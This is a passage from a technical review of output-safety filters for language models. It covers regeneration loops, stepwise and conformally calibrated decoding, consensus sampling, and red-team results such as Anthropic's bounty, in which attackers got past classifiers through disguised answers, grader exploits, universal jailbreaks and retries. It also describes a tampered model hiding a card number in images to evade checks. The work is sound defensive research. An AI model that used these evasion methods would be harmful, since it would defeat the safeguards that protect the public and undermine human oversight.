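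A variant of the method rewarded the generator for answering harmful prompts in a more obviously harmful way, so that the filter would catch the answers. For the 14B model, the filter blocked 305 answers, up from 33, but the harm score also rose from 0.14 to 0.27 because the filter missed some of the harmful answers.

Clearly harmful drafts are a bigger problem in a loop, where each rejection leads to another attempt. Suppose training raises the harmful share of drafts for a prompt from 50% to 90% but cuts the miss rate from 5% to 1%, with false alarms at 2%. With one attempt, the chance of delivering harmful text falls from 2.5% to 0.9%. With up to ten attempts, it rises from 4.9% to 5.7%. Ball and Haupt tested only a single attempt. An operator who uses their method in a loop could stop regenerating as soon as a draft scores as clearly harmful. The operator would also have to measure the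 miss rate again, as with any new generator.

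## Checking in steps during generation, and statistical limits on risk

A loop that checks only finished drafts can throw away a whole answer because of one bad sentence. Other systems check each sentence, claim or token as the generator writes it and redraw only the part that failed. Unlike output classifiers that stop a streamed reply, these systems try a different continuation. Several of these methods come with mathematical limits on error, but the error they limit is not always harmful text.

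### The cost of redrawing whole answers

Suppose a prompt calls for a 20-sentence answer and each sentence has a 20% chance of being harmful, whatever came before it. The classifier misses 5% of harmful sentences and raises no false alarms, so it accepts 81% of sentences. All 20 sentences pass only 1.5% of the time (0.81^20).

| Method | Average number of sentences generated | Refusal | Answer with at least one harmful sentence |
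|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw the whole answer, K = 5 | 97 | 92.8% | 1.6% |
| Redraw the whole answer, no limit | 1,353 | 0% | 22% |
| Redraw each failed sentence, no limit | 25 | 0% | 22% |

Redrawing single sentences gives the same result as unlimited redrawing of whole answers, with about 2% of the work. But it delivers harmful text 14 times as often as the loop with K = 5, which refuses nearly every request. The computation needed for whole drafts limits retries, and checking in steps removes that limit. An operator who switches to step-by-step redrawing therefore needs a separate rule for when to give up.

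The saving can be much larger than in this example. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, point out that each extra step can double the number of whole drafts needed, while the number of tries per step stays the same. According to Parys and colleagues, fewer than 1% of whole drafts are accepted in many tasks with strict formats.

### Openings that lead to harm

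In real text, each sentence depends on the ones before it. Suppose half of a generator's answers to a prompt open with a warning and half with an offer to help. Both openings are harmless, but 10% of the continuations are harmful after the warning and 90% after the offer. The classifier again misses 5% of harmful text and raises no false alarms.

When the system redraws whole answers without limit, 4.8% of the delivered answers are harmful, compared with 15.8% when it keeps the opening and redraws only the continuation. Most drafts that open with the offer fail the check, so redrawing whole answers cuts the share that open this way from 50% to about 14%. Redrawing only the continuation leaves that share at 50%, and the system keeps sampling continuations of a bad opening until the classifier misses a harmful one.

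The system can avoid this if the classifier predicts how the text will end, instead of judging only the text so far. This prediction, called the value, is the probability that the finished text will be safe if the generator carries on as usual. The warning has a value of 90% and the offer 10%. Rohatgi and colleagues show that with exact values, a system can choose one token at a time and still produce the same distribution as whole-text redrawing.

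Exact values usually take too much computation, so developers train a classifier to estimate them, and small errors can build up. In one example from the same paper, a generator writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and a string is valid if it contains no *c*. The estimated value is too high whenever the last letter is an *a*. If the error is 10%, the system picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A string of 1,600 letters then contains about 838 *a*s instead of 800, a difference of nearly two standard deviations. Every string is still valid, but strings with more *a*s are now too likely.

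One remedy is to let the system erase some of what it has written. Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm that randomly adds or erases tokens, with probabilities that depend on the estimated values. They prove that for a broad class of errors, the distortion no longer grows with the length of the text.

Erasing also helps because a mistake often starts before it becomes visible. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) describes a test on partial texts that had led a language model into an error. When the model tried again from the same point, it got 33% right. This rose to 37% when it erased the last token before retrying, and to 79% when it erased the last eight. However, a chatbot can't show users text that it may still erase.

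### Value-filtered decoding

The method that Einbinder and colleagues published in May 2026 never erases anything. It runs a small loop for every token:

```
repeat until the answer ends:
    draw up to K candidates for the next token
    keep the first one whose value is at least c
    if none qualifies, keep the one with the highest value
```

The main experiments used K = 40 candidates. To save time, the system draws one candidate first and the other 39 only if that one fails. The classifier is a small neural network that reads the generator's internal activity. The researchers trained it on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 replies each, using Llama 3.1 8B to label the replies safe or unsafe.

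If the values are exact and at least one possible token always qualifies, the filter never lowers the chance of a safe ending and keeps it at or above the cutoff c. When every candidate token for a prompt leads towards harm, none qualifies. The system then picks the least bad one and continues, because the algorithm has no way to refuse.

The researchers were mainly concerned with a different error, which is changing a reply that would have been safe anyway. With exact values, the cutoff limits this too. Consider all the unfiltered replies to a prompt whose value drops below c at some point. Fewer than a share c of them end safely, so for each one that ends in harm, at most c/(1 − c) end safely. Since a share p of all replies are harmful and 1 − p are safe, the filter changes at most this share of the safe replies:

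c/(1 − c) × p/(1 − p)

With p = 10% and a cutoff of 0.5, the formula gives a limit of 11%. On a hard prompt with p = 95%, it gives 1,900%, which is too high to limit anything.

The trained classifier's predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the part of the reply. The researchers therefore used conformal calibration to choose the cutoff, because it doesn't require accurate predictions.

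### Conformal calibration with nine replies

Conformal calibration sets a threshold by ranking examples not used in training. To use it here, the operator collects safe replies that the generator wrote without the filter and records the lowest value each reached. The filter would have changed a reply only if the reply's lowest value was below the threshold.

Suppose there are nine safe replies with these lowest values:

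0.31, 0.48, 0.62, 0.70, 0.77, 0.81, 0.88, 0.93, 0.97

The operator wants the filter to change at most 20% of safe replies and sets the cutoff at 0.48, the second-lowest of the nine values. A tenth safe reply falls below the cutoff only if it ranks lowest or second lowest among the ten. If it comes from the same source as the other nine, it is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so the chance is 2 in 10, or 20%. For n replies and a target α, the cutoff is the k-th lowest value, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

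The 20% is an average over all the sets of nine replies the operator could have collected. For any one set, the true rate typically differs from 20% by about 12 percentage points. With 860 safe replies, roughly the number Einbinder and colleagues had for two of their datasets, the typical difference falls to 1.4 points.

The limit holds however bad the classifier is, but a bad classifier makes the filter useless. A classifier that scored replies at random would change 20% of both the safe and the harmful replies.

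An operator could calibrate a gatekeeper classifier's miss rate in the same way, using drafts that people have labelled harmful. With nine such drafts, setting the threshold at the second-lowest harm score would limit the miss rate to 20%. A limit of 1% would require at least 99 drafts. These limits apply to the average miss rate over prompts, so they can't replace the worst-case m in the bound Km.

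Other researchers calibrate filters that delete false claims from answers. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that these filters often leave answers incomplete or unhelpful, and that using a language model to fill the gaps can introduce new false claims.

### What the filter did to replies

The table shows results for prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. The first column gives the researchers' target for the share of safe replies that the filter changes. Without the filter, 84% of replies were harmless.

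| Target | Harmless | Helpful | Same as without the filter | Used the least-bad fallback | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 50% | 83% | 0.5% | 69 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 64% | 1.5% | 65 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45% | 44% | 4.5% | 62 |
| 65% | 96% | 43% | 31% | 9.5% | 57 |
| 85% | 96% | 42% | 13% | 68% | 45 |

With a target of 45%, the share of harmful replies fell from 16% to 6.5%, so the large gains came only when the researchers let the filter change nearly half of the safe replies. A changed reply is usually still an answer, so this does less harm than it sounds. Part of the fall in helpfulness is intentional, since the grader counted refusing to help with a crime as unhelpful.

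With a target of 5%, the filter changed 17% of all replies without making them measurably safer. If it changed only 5% of the safe replies, it must have changed most of the harmful ones, and many of those must have stayed harmful. Steering can also make a reply more harmful. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the unfiltered model declined and suggested reading about their history, while the filtered model began to describe how to make one. In a more successful case, the filter turned tips for an aspiring jewel thief into tips on appraising jewellery.

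Llama 3.1 8B supplied the labels for training and calibration, and also graded the results. At least one of the researchers checked 280 of its safety labels and agreed with 91.4% of them. If Llama fails to recognise some kind of harmful text, the filter will learn to allow it, and Llama will also grade it as harmless in the results.

The researchers also tested the filter with random noise added to the values. With noise that varied twice as much as the values themselves, 87.5% to 94.5% of replies were harmless across three datasets, compared with 76% to 86% without the filter. This suggests the filter can tolerate random errors, which differ from one token to the next, but the test doesn't cover a classifier that fails to recognise a kind of harm and so makes the same mistake at every token.

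### Claim-by-claim checks

The system in *C-SafeGen* checks larger pieces and can erase them:

1. The generator writes until it is likely to produce a full stop or a new line, and the current piece has reached a minimum length. The system treats this piece as a claim.
2. A guard model scores the answer so far. If the score for "safe" doesn't exceed the highest score for any type of harm by a set margin, the system erases the latest claim and the generator tries again.
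3. If the generator has written many more tokens than the answer has kept, the system concludes that progress has stalled. It then disturbs the generator's stored internal activity, for example by adding noise, to get more varied continuations.
4. The system saves the guard model's computations for accepted claims, so it doesn't have to process them again.

The method took about 7 seconds per prompt, or less than 5 with the saved computations. Picking the best of ten whole answers took more than 40 seconds, and the guard model rated the resulting answers as riskier.

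According to the paper's third theorem, checking claim by claim, without step 3, produces the same distribution of answers as redrawing whole texts. Its main condition is that once the guard flags part of an answer, it would flag any continuation too. The two openings show that this condition isn't enough to make the distributions match. With a perfect guard, redrawing whole answers would leave the offer to help in 10% of answers, while checking claim by claim would leave it in 50%, because that method never redraws an opening that passed.

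### A ceiling on the average score

*C-SafeGen* also gives a ceiling on risk. The operator runs the system on N prompts and averages the guard model's harm scores for the final answers. If the average is A, one ceiling r is the solution above A to

A ln(A/r) + (1 − A) ln((1 − A)/(1 − r)) = ln(1/δ)/N

where δ is the accepted chance that the true average exceeds the ceiling. A second inequality, based on the binomial distribution, gives another ceiling, and the method uses the lower of the two. With 100 prompts, an average score of 5% and δ = 10%, the two ceilings are 11.1% and 10.7%. With 1,000 prompts and the same average, the lower ceiling is about 6.4%. If every score is zero and δ is 5%, the ceiling is about 3/N, the rule of three from the story generator's test.

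An operator may want to test several settings and use one that meets a target. With 20 settings, an unsafe one could easily look safe by luck. The method therefore divides δ among the settings. To keep the total chance of certifying an unsafe setting within 10%, it uses a δ of only 0.5% for each of the 20 tests.

The paper's theorem is worded as a ceiling on each answer's risk, but the proof covers only the average risk over prompts. In the experiments, the measured averages stayed below their ceilings, and every certified setting met its 10% target.

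The bigger problem is that the guard model measures the risk as well as running the loop. The loop delivers only texts that this model accepts. If accepted texts count as zero risk, the ceiling after 1,000 deliveries is 0.23% at δ = 10%, even for the hard prompt from earlier sections, where 49.2% of delivered texts are harmful if there is no attempt limit. The formula would still be useful if people labelled the delivered texts instead, and the ceiling would then apply to the harm that those people can recognise.

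### When calibration fails

Both kinds of calibration assume that prompts in deployment resemble those used for calibration. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested what happens when they don't, using tasks such as answering questions and finding names in text. The system withheld any answer whose confidence score was below a calibrated threshold. Kotte applied thresholds calibrated on one dataset to another on which the model's error rate without filtering exceeded the target. The error rate among the delivered answers still exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases.

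Kotte tried adjusting the threshold as results came in, at seven different speeds, but none solved the problem. A stricter monitor, which was given the correct outcome for every input, avoided the mistake by certifying none of the 16. An operator checking for harm would rarely have that information, because someone would have to label the withheld texts as well as the delivered ones.

Some targets are out of reach even with perfect calibration. If a share p of drafts is harmful and at most a share r of the accepted texts may be, the classifier must reject at least this share of drafts:

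(p − r)/(1 − r)

For the hard prompt with p = 95% and a target of 1%, a block-once filter would have to refuse 94.9% of requests, even with a perfect classifier. A loop could replace the rejected drafts, but it would need an average of about 20 drafts per answer.

*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that when a system has several stages, limiting the risk at each stage doesn't guarantee that the whole system stays within its overall limit. For example, if two stages can each add harmful text to 1% of requests, the total could be 2%.

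### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues designed consensus sampling for harm that nobody can detect by inspecting the output, such as a message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. It needs no classifier or definition of harm because it compares the probabilities that several models assign to a draft.

Suppose there are three models, and the operator assumes that at least two are safe without knowing which. The models have a 4%, 6% and 50% chance, respectively, of writing a particular draft. The algorithm picks one model at random to write, so this draft comes up 20% of the time, the average of the three percentages. The algorithm accepts it with probability 5/20, where 5 is the average of the two lowest percentages. The draft therefore has a 5% chance of being delivered in each round.

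That 5% can't exceed the average for any two of the models, including the two safest. Adding up this bound for all harmful texts over R rounds gives the theorem mentioned earlier, which limits the risk to R times the average for the s safest models. If the two safe models each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing harmful output, the chance over four rounds is at most four in a million, even if the third model always produces harmful output.

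The results depend heavily on s, the assumed number of safe models. With s = 3, the algorithm accepts every draft, so a tampered model determines the output a third of the time. With s = 2 but only one safe model, the average risk of the two safest models could be 50%, and the theorem then gives no useful guarantee. With s = 1, a single safe model is enough, but any model can block all output by assigning zero probability to the other models' drafts.

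To keep this guarantee, the method sometimes abstains. How often depends on the overlap between the safe models. For two safe models, this is the sum, over all possible texts, of the lower of their two probabilities. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for 10 rounds and 12% for 20. But the limit on risk rises with more rounds, and after 20 it is 20 times the safe models' average. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between ordinary language models can shrink exponentially with the length of the text. Overlap is more likely for short, tightly specified answers, such as yes or no or a chemical formula.

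A test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources. Two sources were ordinary runs of the same image model, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would deliver a tampered picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never delivered one, though with only 30 prompts the true rate could be as high as 12%. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

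Even in this easy case, where the two ordinary sources agreed completely, the theory predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%. The tampered source gave ordinary pictures a probability of zero, which halved the average of the two lowest probabilities. Abstention would be more frequent with two independently trained models, because their probabilities would agree less.

The limit also applies to each request separately. An unsafe model can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information per output, or 2 bits when R = 3. The card number in the experiment was 67 bits long, so leaking all of it would take at least 34 outputs.

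### What each method guarantees, and for whom

| Method | What the guarantee limits | Whom it covers | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-filtered decoding (Einbinder and colleagues) | The share of safe replies that the filter changes | Users whose replies would have been safe, on average | New kinds of prompts, or wrong safety labels |
| Claim-by-claim checks (*C-SafeGen*) | The guard model's average harm score | All users together, on average | New kinds of prompts; harm that the guard misses doesn't count |
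| Consensus sampling (Kalai and colleagues) | The chance of harmful output, relative to the safest models | Every user, for each request | Fewer safe models than assumed |

Only consensus sampling limits actual harm on each prompt, but it is also the hardest to use for long answers. The guarantee for value-filtered decoding protects the usefulness of safe replies. The evidence that this method reduces harm comes from experiments, not from the calibration.

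The average rate of harmful text can also be low when the rate for some prompts is high. With the earlier mix of 99% ordinary and 1% hard prompts, a loop with no attempt limit delivers harmful text for about 0.54% of requests. With enough labelled data, an operator could correctly certify a rate below 1%, yet people who sent hard prompts would receive harmful text about half the time. If the share of hard prompts then rose to 5%, the average would rise to 2.5% and exceed the certified limit, even though the system had not changed.

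## Filters under deliberate attack

A user who gets a refusal can send the request again, so there are two loops, the system's and the user's. Let q be the chance that the system answers one request with harmful text. If requests are independent, the chance that at least one of n requests succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose an attacker has a prompt that produces harmful drafts 95% of the time. A strict classifier misses 0.53% of those drafts and wrongly rejects 2% of harmless ones. If the system generates one draft per request and refuses when the classifier rejects it, the chance q that a request returns a harmful draft is 0.5%.

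| Drafts allowed per request | q | 10 requests | 100 requests | 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| K = 5 | 2.2% | 20.3% | 89.7% | Over 99.9% |
| K = 20 | 6.2% | 47.3% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

With K = 5, the system writes about 4.5 drafts on average for this prompt, so q is about 4.5 times as high as it would be without retries. The attacker's chance of success depends on the total number of drafts, and most of them come from internal retries that the operator pays for.

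### Limits on accounts

An operator can end a user's retry loop early by suspending the account. If it does so after three refusals, an attacker has a 1.6% chance of getting harmful text before the suspension when K = 1, and an 8.4% chance when K = 5, because the classifier then has to reject five drafts before each refusal.

The operator can avoid this increase by counting rejected drafts instead of refusals. If the system suspends the account at the third rejected draft, even in the middle of a request, the chance is 1.6% regardless of the attempt limit. The system then has to log rejected drafts that the user never saw.

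A simple count of rejections would eventually catch innocent users too. This classifier rejects about 3% of drafts for ordinary prompts, so a typical user would reach three rejections after about 100 requests. A better rule is to suspend accounts with three rejections in ten drafts. An innocent user has about a 0.3% chance of that in any ten drafts, while the attacker is almost certain to be suspended. But attackers can open new accounts, and with 44 of them the chance of at least one success is back to about 50%.

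Real attack attempts are not independent, because attackers change their wording after each failure, and a wording that works once may work every time. Operators can use logs to find a successful attack and retrain the classifier. They can also use them to decide how the system treats particular users. OpenAI, for example, is more conservative with accounts it assesses as higher risk.

### Training a filter from written rules

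The best-documented large test of output filtering under attack comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Its purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. The researchers trained the classifiers like this:

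1. They wrote a list of rules, the "constitution", naming forbidden and permitted kinds of content. Purifying a restricted chemical is forbidden, for instance, and explaining school chemistry is permitted.
2. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category.
3. They varied these texts by translating and paraphrasing them and by adding known styles of attack. A language model also invented new attacks.
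4. They trained the classifiers on the results, along with a separate pool of harmless text.

The output classifier estimates, at every token, how likely it is that the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the system stops the reply. A stopped reply can't resume, so its highest estimate determines whether it is stopped. Training on that maximum from the start was unstable because the classifier learned from only one token per text. Training therefore began with the estimate at each token and gradually shifted to the maximum.

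### Two months of paid attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively participated. They looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

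A language model graded each answer against a list of key information from an unrestricted model's answers. An answer counted if it scored at least half the unrestricted model's average. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, though nine did on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions.

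Many of the best reports exploited the grading. Some asked a milder version of the question, and others produced very long answers that happened to include items on the list. The researchers think that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

A programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Operators therefore have to test the code that acts on the classifier's output as well as the classifier itself.

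The prototype's main weakness was refusing about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for ordinary use. The company then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons and tested it on about 10,000 machine-generated attacks. The classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

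For a week in February 2025, Anthropic also invited the public to attack a system focused on chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the project, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with the system. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

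In the demo, the user's loop was to try, get feedback from an automatic grader, and try again. Criminals would lack that feedback and would have to follow the instructions to learn whether the instructions worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could retrain them and investigate people who repeatedly triggered them.

### Whether the replies stopped in time

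A filter that stops a streamed reply can act too late, after the user has read something dangerous. To check for this, Sharma and colleagues cut each flagged answer at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. A language model then judged whether the part the user would have seen was harmful.

It found 117 harmful fragments, or 1.17% of the attacks. The system completely missed 3.3% of the attacks. Late stops are a smaller problem than complete misses, but still a substantial one. A loop that checks whole drafts before showing them avoids late stops.

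### Blocking is not regenerating

Constitutional Classifiers block a flagged reply without generating another, so all of these results are for K = 1. They show that an output classifier can make attacks much harder, but not how a loop built around the same classifier would perform. Attackers would probably succeed more often against the loop.

One of the paper's comparisons gives a rough idea of how much higher. The researchers replayed a random tenth of the prompts from the paid attacks:

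| Protection | Share of prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Safety training only | About 14% |
| With the input classifier | 2% |
| With both classifiers | 0.5% |

The output classifier missed about a quarter of the harmful answers that remained after the input check. Suppose the prompts behind these answers always produce harmful drafts, and the classifier has an independent 25% chance of missing each draft. A loop with five attempts would then deliver harmful text for 76% of these prompts, and the overall attack success rate would rise from 0.5% to about 1.5%. If the classifier instead misses drafts from the same prompts every time, retries would add nothing. The experiment doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

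The cost of checking is a weak reason to avoid retries. In the sample the researchers used to estimate costs, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average reply about 600, so the output classifier reads only about 3% of the text the two classifiers process.

### The 2026 successor

The original output classifier read the answer without the question, and attackers exploited this by having the model disguise its answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the conversation. This caught more attacks but took 50% more compute, so they added a lightweight first stage that selects which conversations need further checking.

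In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the generator's internal activity. It sent about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic to a second classifier. The system then combined the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45, and flagged 0.05% of all traffic. So fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated conversations would have ended in a refusal.

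The researchers paid people to attack four versions. They called an attack high-risk if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Cost relative to the older design | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
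| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final version uses far less compute, but the evidence that it is more robust is weaker. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. But according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

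Cunningham and colleagues report a more encouraging result for combining classifiers than Karne did. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe and the second classifier together let through considerably fewer attacks than either did alone. The pair's scores were also less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which overstates the benefit of combining them, but equal weights worked nearly as well. In Karne's test, the generator had stopped recognising the requests as harmful, which may be the hardest case for a probe.

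Another way to handle false alarms is escalation, in which a better classifier checks the same draft instead of the generator redrawing it. The second classifier checks only what the first one flags, so it can't catch a harmful draft that the first one clears. The first classifier therefore has to flag generously. This is practical because a flag at that stage leads to a second check, which takes some computation, rather than to a refusal.

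### Filters in current products

OpenAI also uses two stages. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips that reviews how developers screen traffic, a fast classifier checks conversations with GPT-5's thinking models for biological topics. A reasoning model then allows or blocks the response.

OpenAI has also made the generator more resistant to jailbreaks. In its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher refusal rate lowers the harmful share p but doesn't measure the classifier's miss rate.

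Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, comes closer to a regeneration loop. When a classifier flags a request or an answer, a less capable Claude model answers instead. This amounts to one regeneration by a different model, which can give an attacker less help even if it complies. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as its fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, because the classifiers sent so many of the tasks to Opus 4.8.

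Anthropic deliberately set the threshold to block many requests that were probably harmless. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the rules and retraining the biology classifier cut fallbacks on biology questions by about 85%. The company also checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful content, but it published no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change let more of that content through.

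Fable 5's launch also showed that attackers could still get past this design, in which the fallback model helps only if the classifier fires. On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that a jailbreak found by Amazon's researchers had alarmed officials. The model returned on July 1 with what Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes as additional limitations.

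Official tests show that safeguards are improving unevenly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For some kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the more resistant one. According to the UK government, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

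The protection can also be very narrow, so an operator can't assume that a filter that works well for one kind of harm will protect against another. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes improvements in protection to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models.

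### A single forbidden topic

Even a single forbidden topic can be hard to block. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried only to stop language models from helping people make bombs. They counted an answer as harmful only if it would let a schoolchild build a lethal device and went well beyond Wikipedia. People graded the answers, because an automatic grader would by definition be a perfect defence if it were also used as the filter.

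Safety training, extra training on known attacks and five existing classifiers each failed against at least one kind of attack. The researchers then built their own classifier from GPT-4o. It reads the question and answer together, works through a checklist and blocks the answer if any item raises concern. It also blocks the answer if its own output departs from the expected format, since an attack may have caused the change. The system replaces a blocked answer with a refusal, so it too has K = 1.

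The researchers compared classifiers by finding the threshold at which each would stop every successful attack, then measuring the share of harmless requests it would refuse at that threshold. They considered a classifier broken if that share exceeded 5%. Their own scored 0.12% on four kinds of attack. Four of the other five exceeded 5% on at least three kinds. The fifth, also built on GPT-4o, exceeded 5% only on attacks that tried to deceive the classifier through the content of the answer, where it scored 100%. The researchers didn't test it on one of the other kinds.

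But the new classifier consistently missed one of 321 previously published attacks. It has no adjustable threshold, so it could stop that attack only by refusing everything, which made its score 100%. The researchers had also improved the classifier in response to some of their attacks, which makes its good results less surprising.

This miss shows why an average q can mislead. One success in 321 is a rate of 0.3%, and the independence formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 321 tries. But an attacker who tried each published attack once would be certain to find the one that works, and could then use it every time. Neither a lower attempt limit nor a better fallback would help then, because the first draft would already pass.

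### A wrapper that may have increased harm

Adding an outside safety layer can also make a model comply with more harmful requests. *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety wrapper for models that the operator can't retrain. In one test, the wrapper raised the share of harmful requests that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex complied with from 0.0% to 3.3%.

The wrapper uses keyword rules to score each request's risk, adds safety instructions to the prompt and marks text from outside sources as untrusted. If the risk score is high and the reply looks like a set of instructions, the wrapper replaces the reply with a refusal. Because it contains no classifier model and never regenerates an answer, the result is not evidence against gatekeeper classifiers.

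The 3.3% result is also weak evidence of harm. The test ran 75 harmful requests twice each, so 3.3% is about five replies, and none of the study's paired comparisons in that round was statistically significant. An earlier version raised the figure from 1.3% to 10.7% on the same model, also without a significant difference overall. A later test used 290 new items and a corrected grader. In that test, the unsafe rate for all attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex was 2.3% without the wrapper and 1.9% with it.

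Khan and colleagues blame sentences they had added to reduce needless refusals. When the keyword rules found nothing suspicious, the wrapper included these sentences, which said so and encouraged the model to complete the task. Simple disguises cut the share of attacks that triggered the rules from 38.7% to 0.4%, so the model received this encouragement with most disguised attacks.

In a further test, two other models received 25 disguised harmful tasks that involved using tools. The wrapper raised the number completed from zero to four for one model and from three to seven for the other. Rewording the encouragement reduced these numbers to zero and two, but the models also refused more harmless tasks.

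The wrapper's check on replies depended on the same keyword rules, so a disguised request could get a low risk score, receive encouragement and avoid the output check. A gatekeeper classifier that scores every draft doesn't have this weakness, as long as the system never tells the generator that a request has passed an earlier check.
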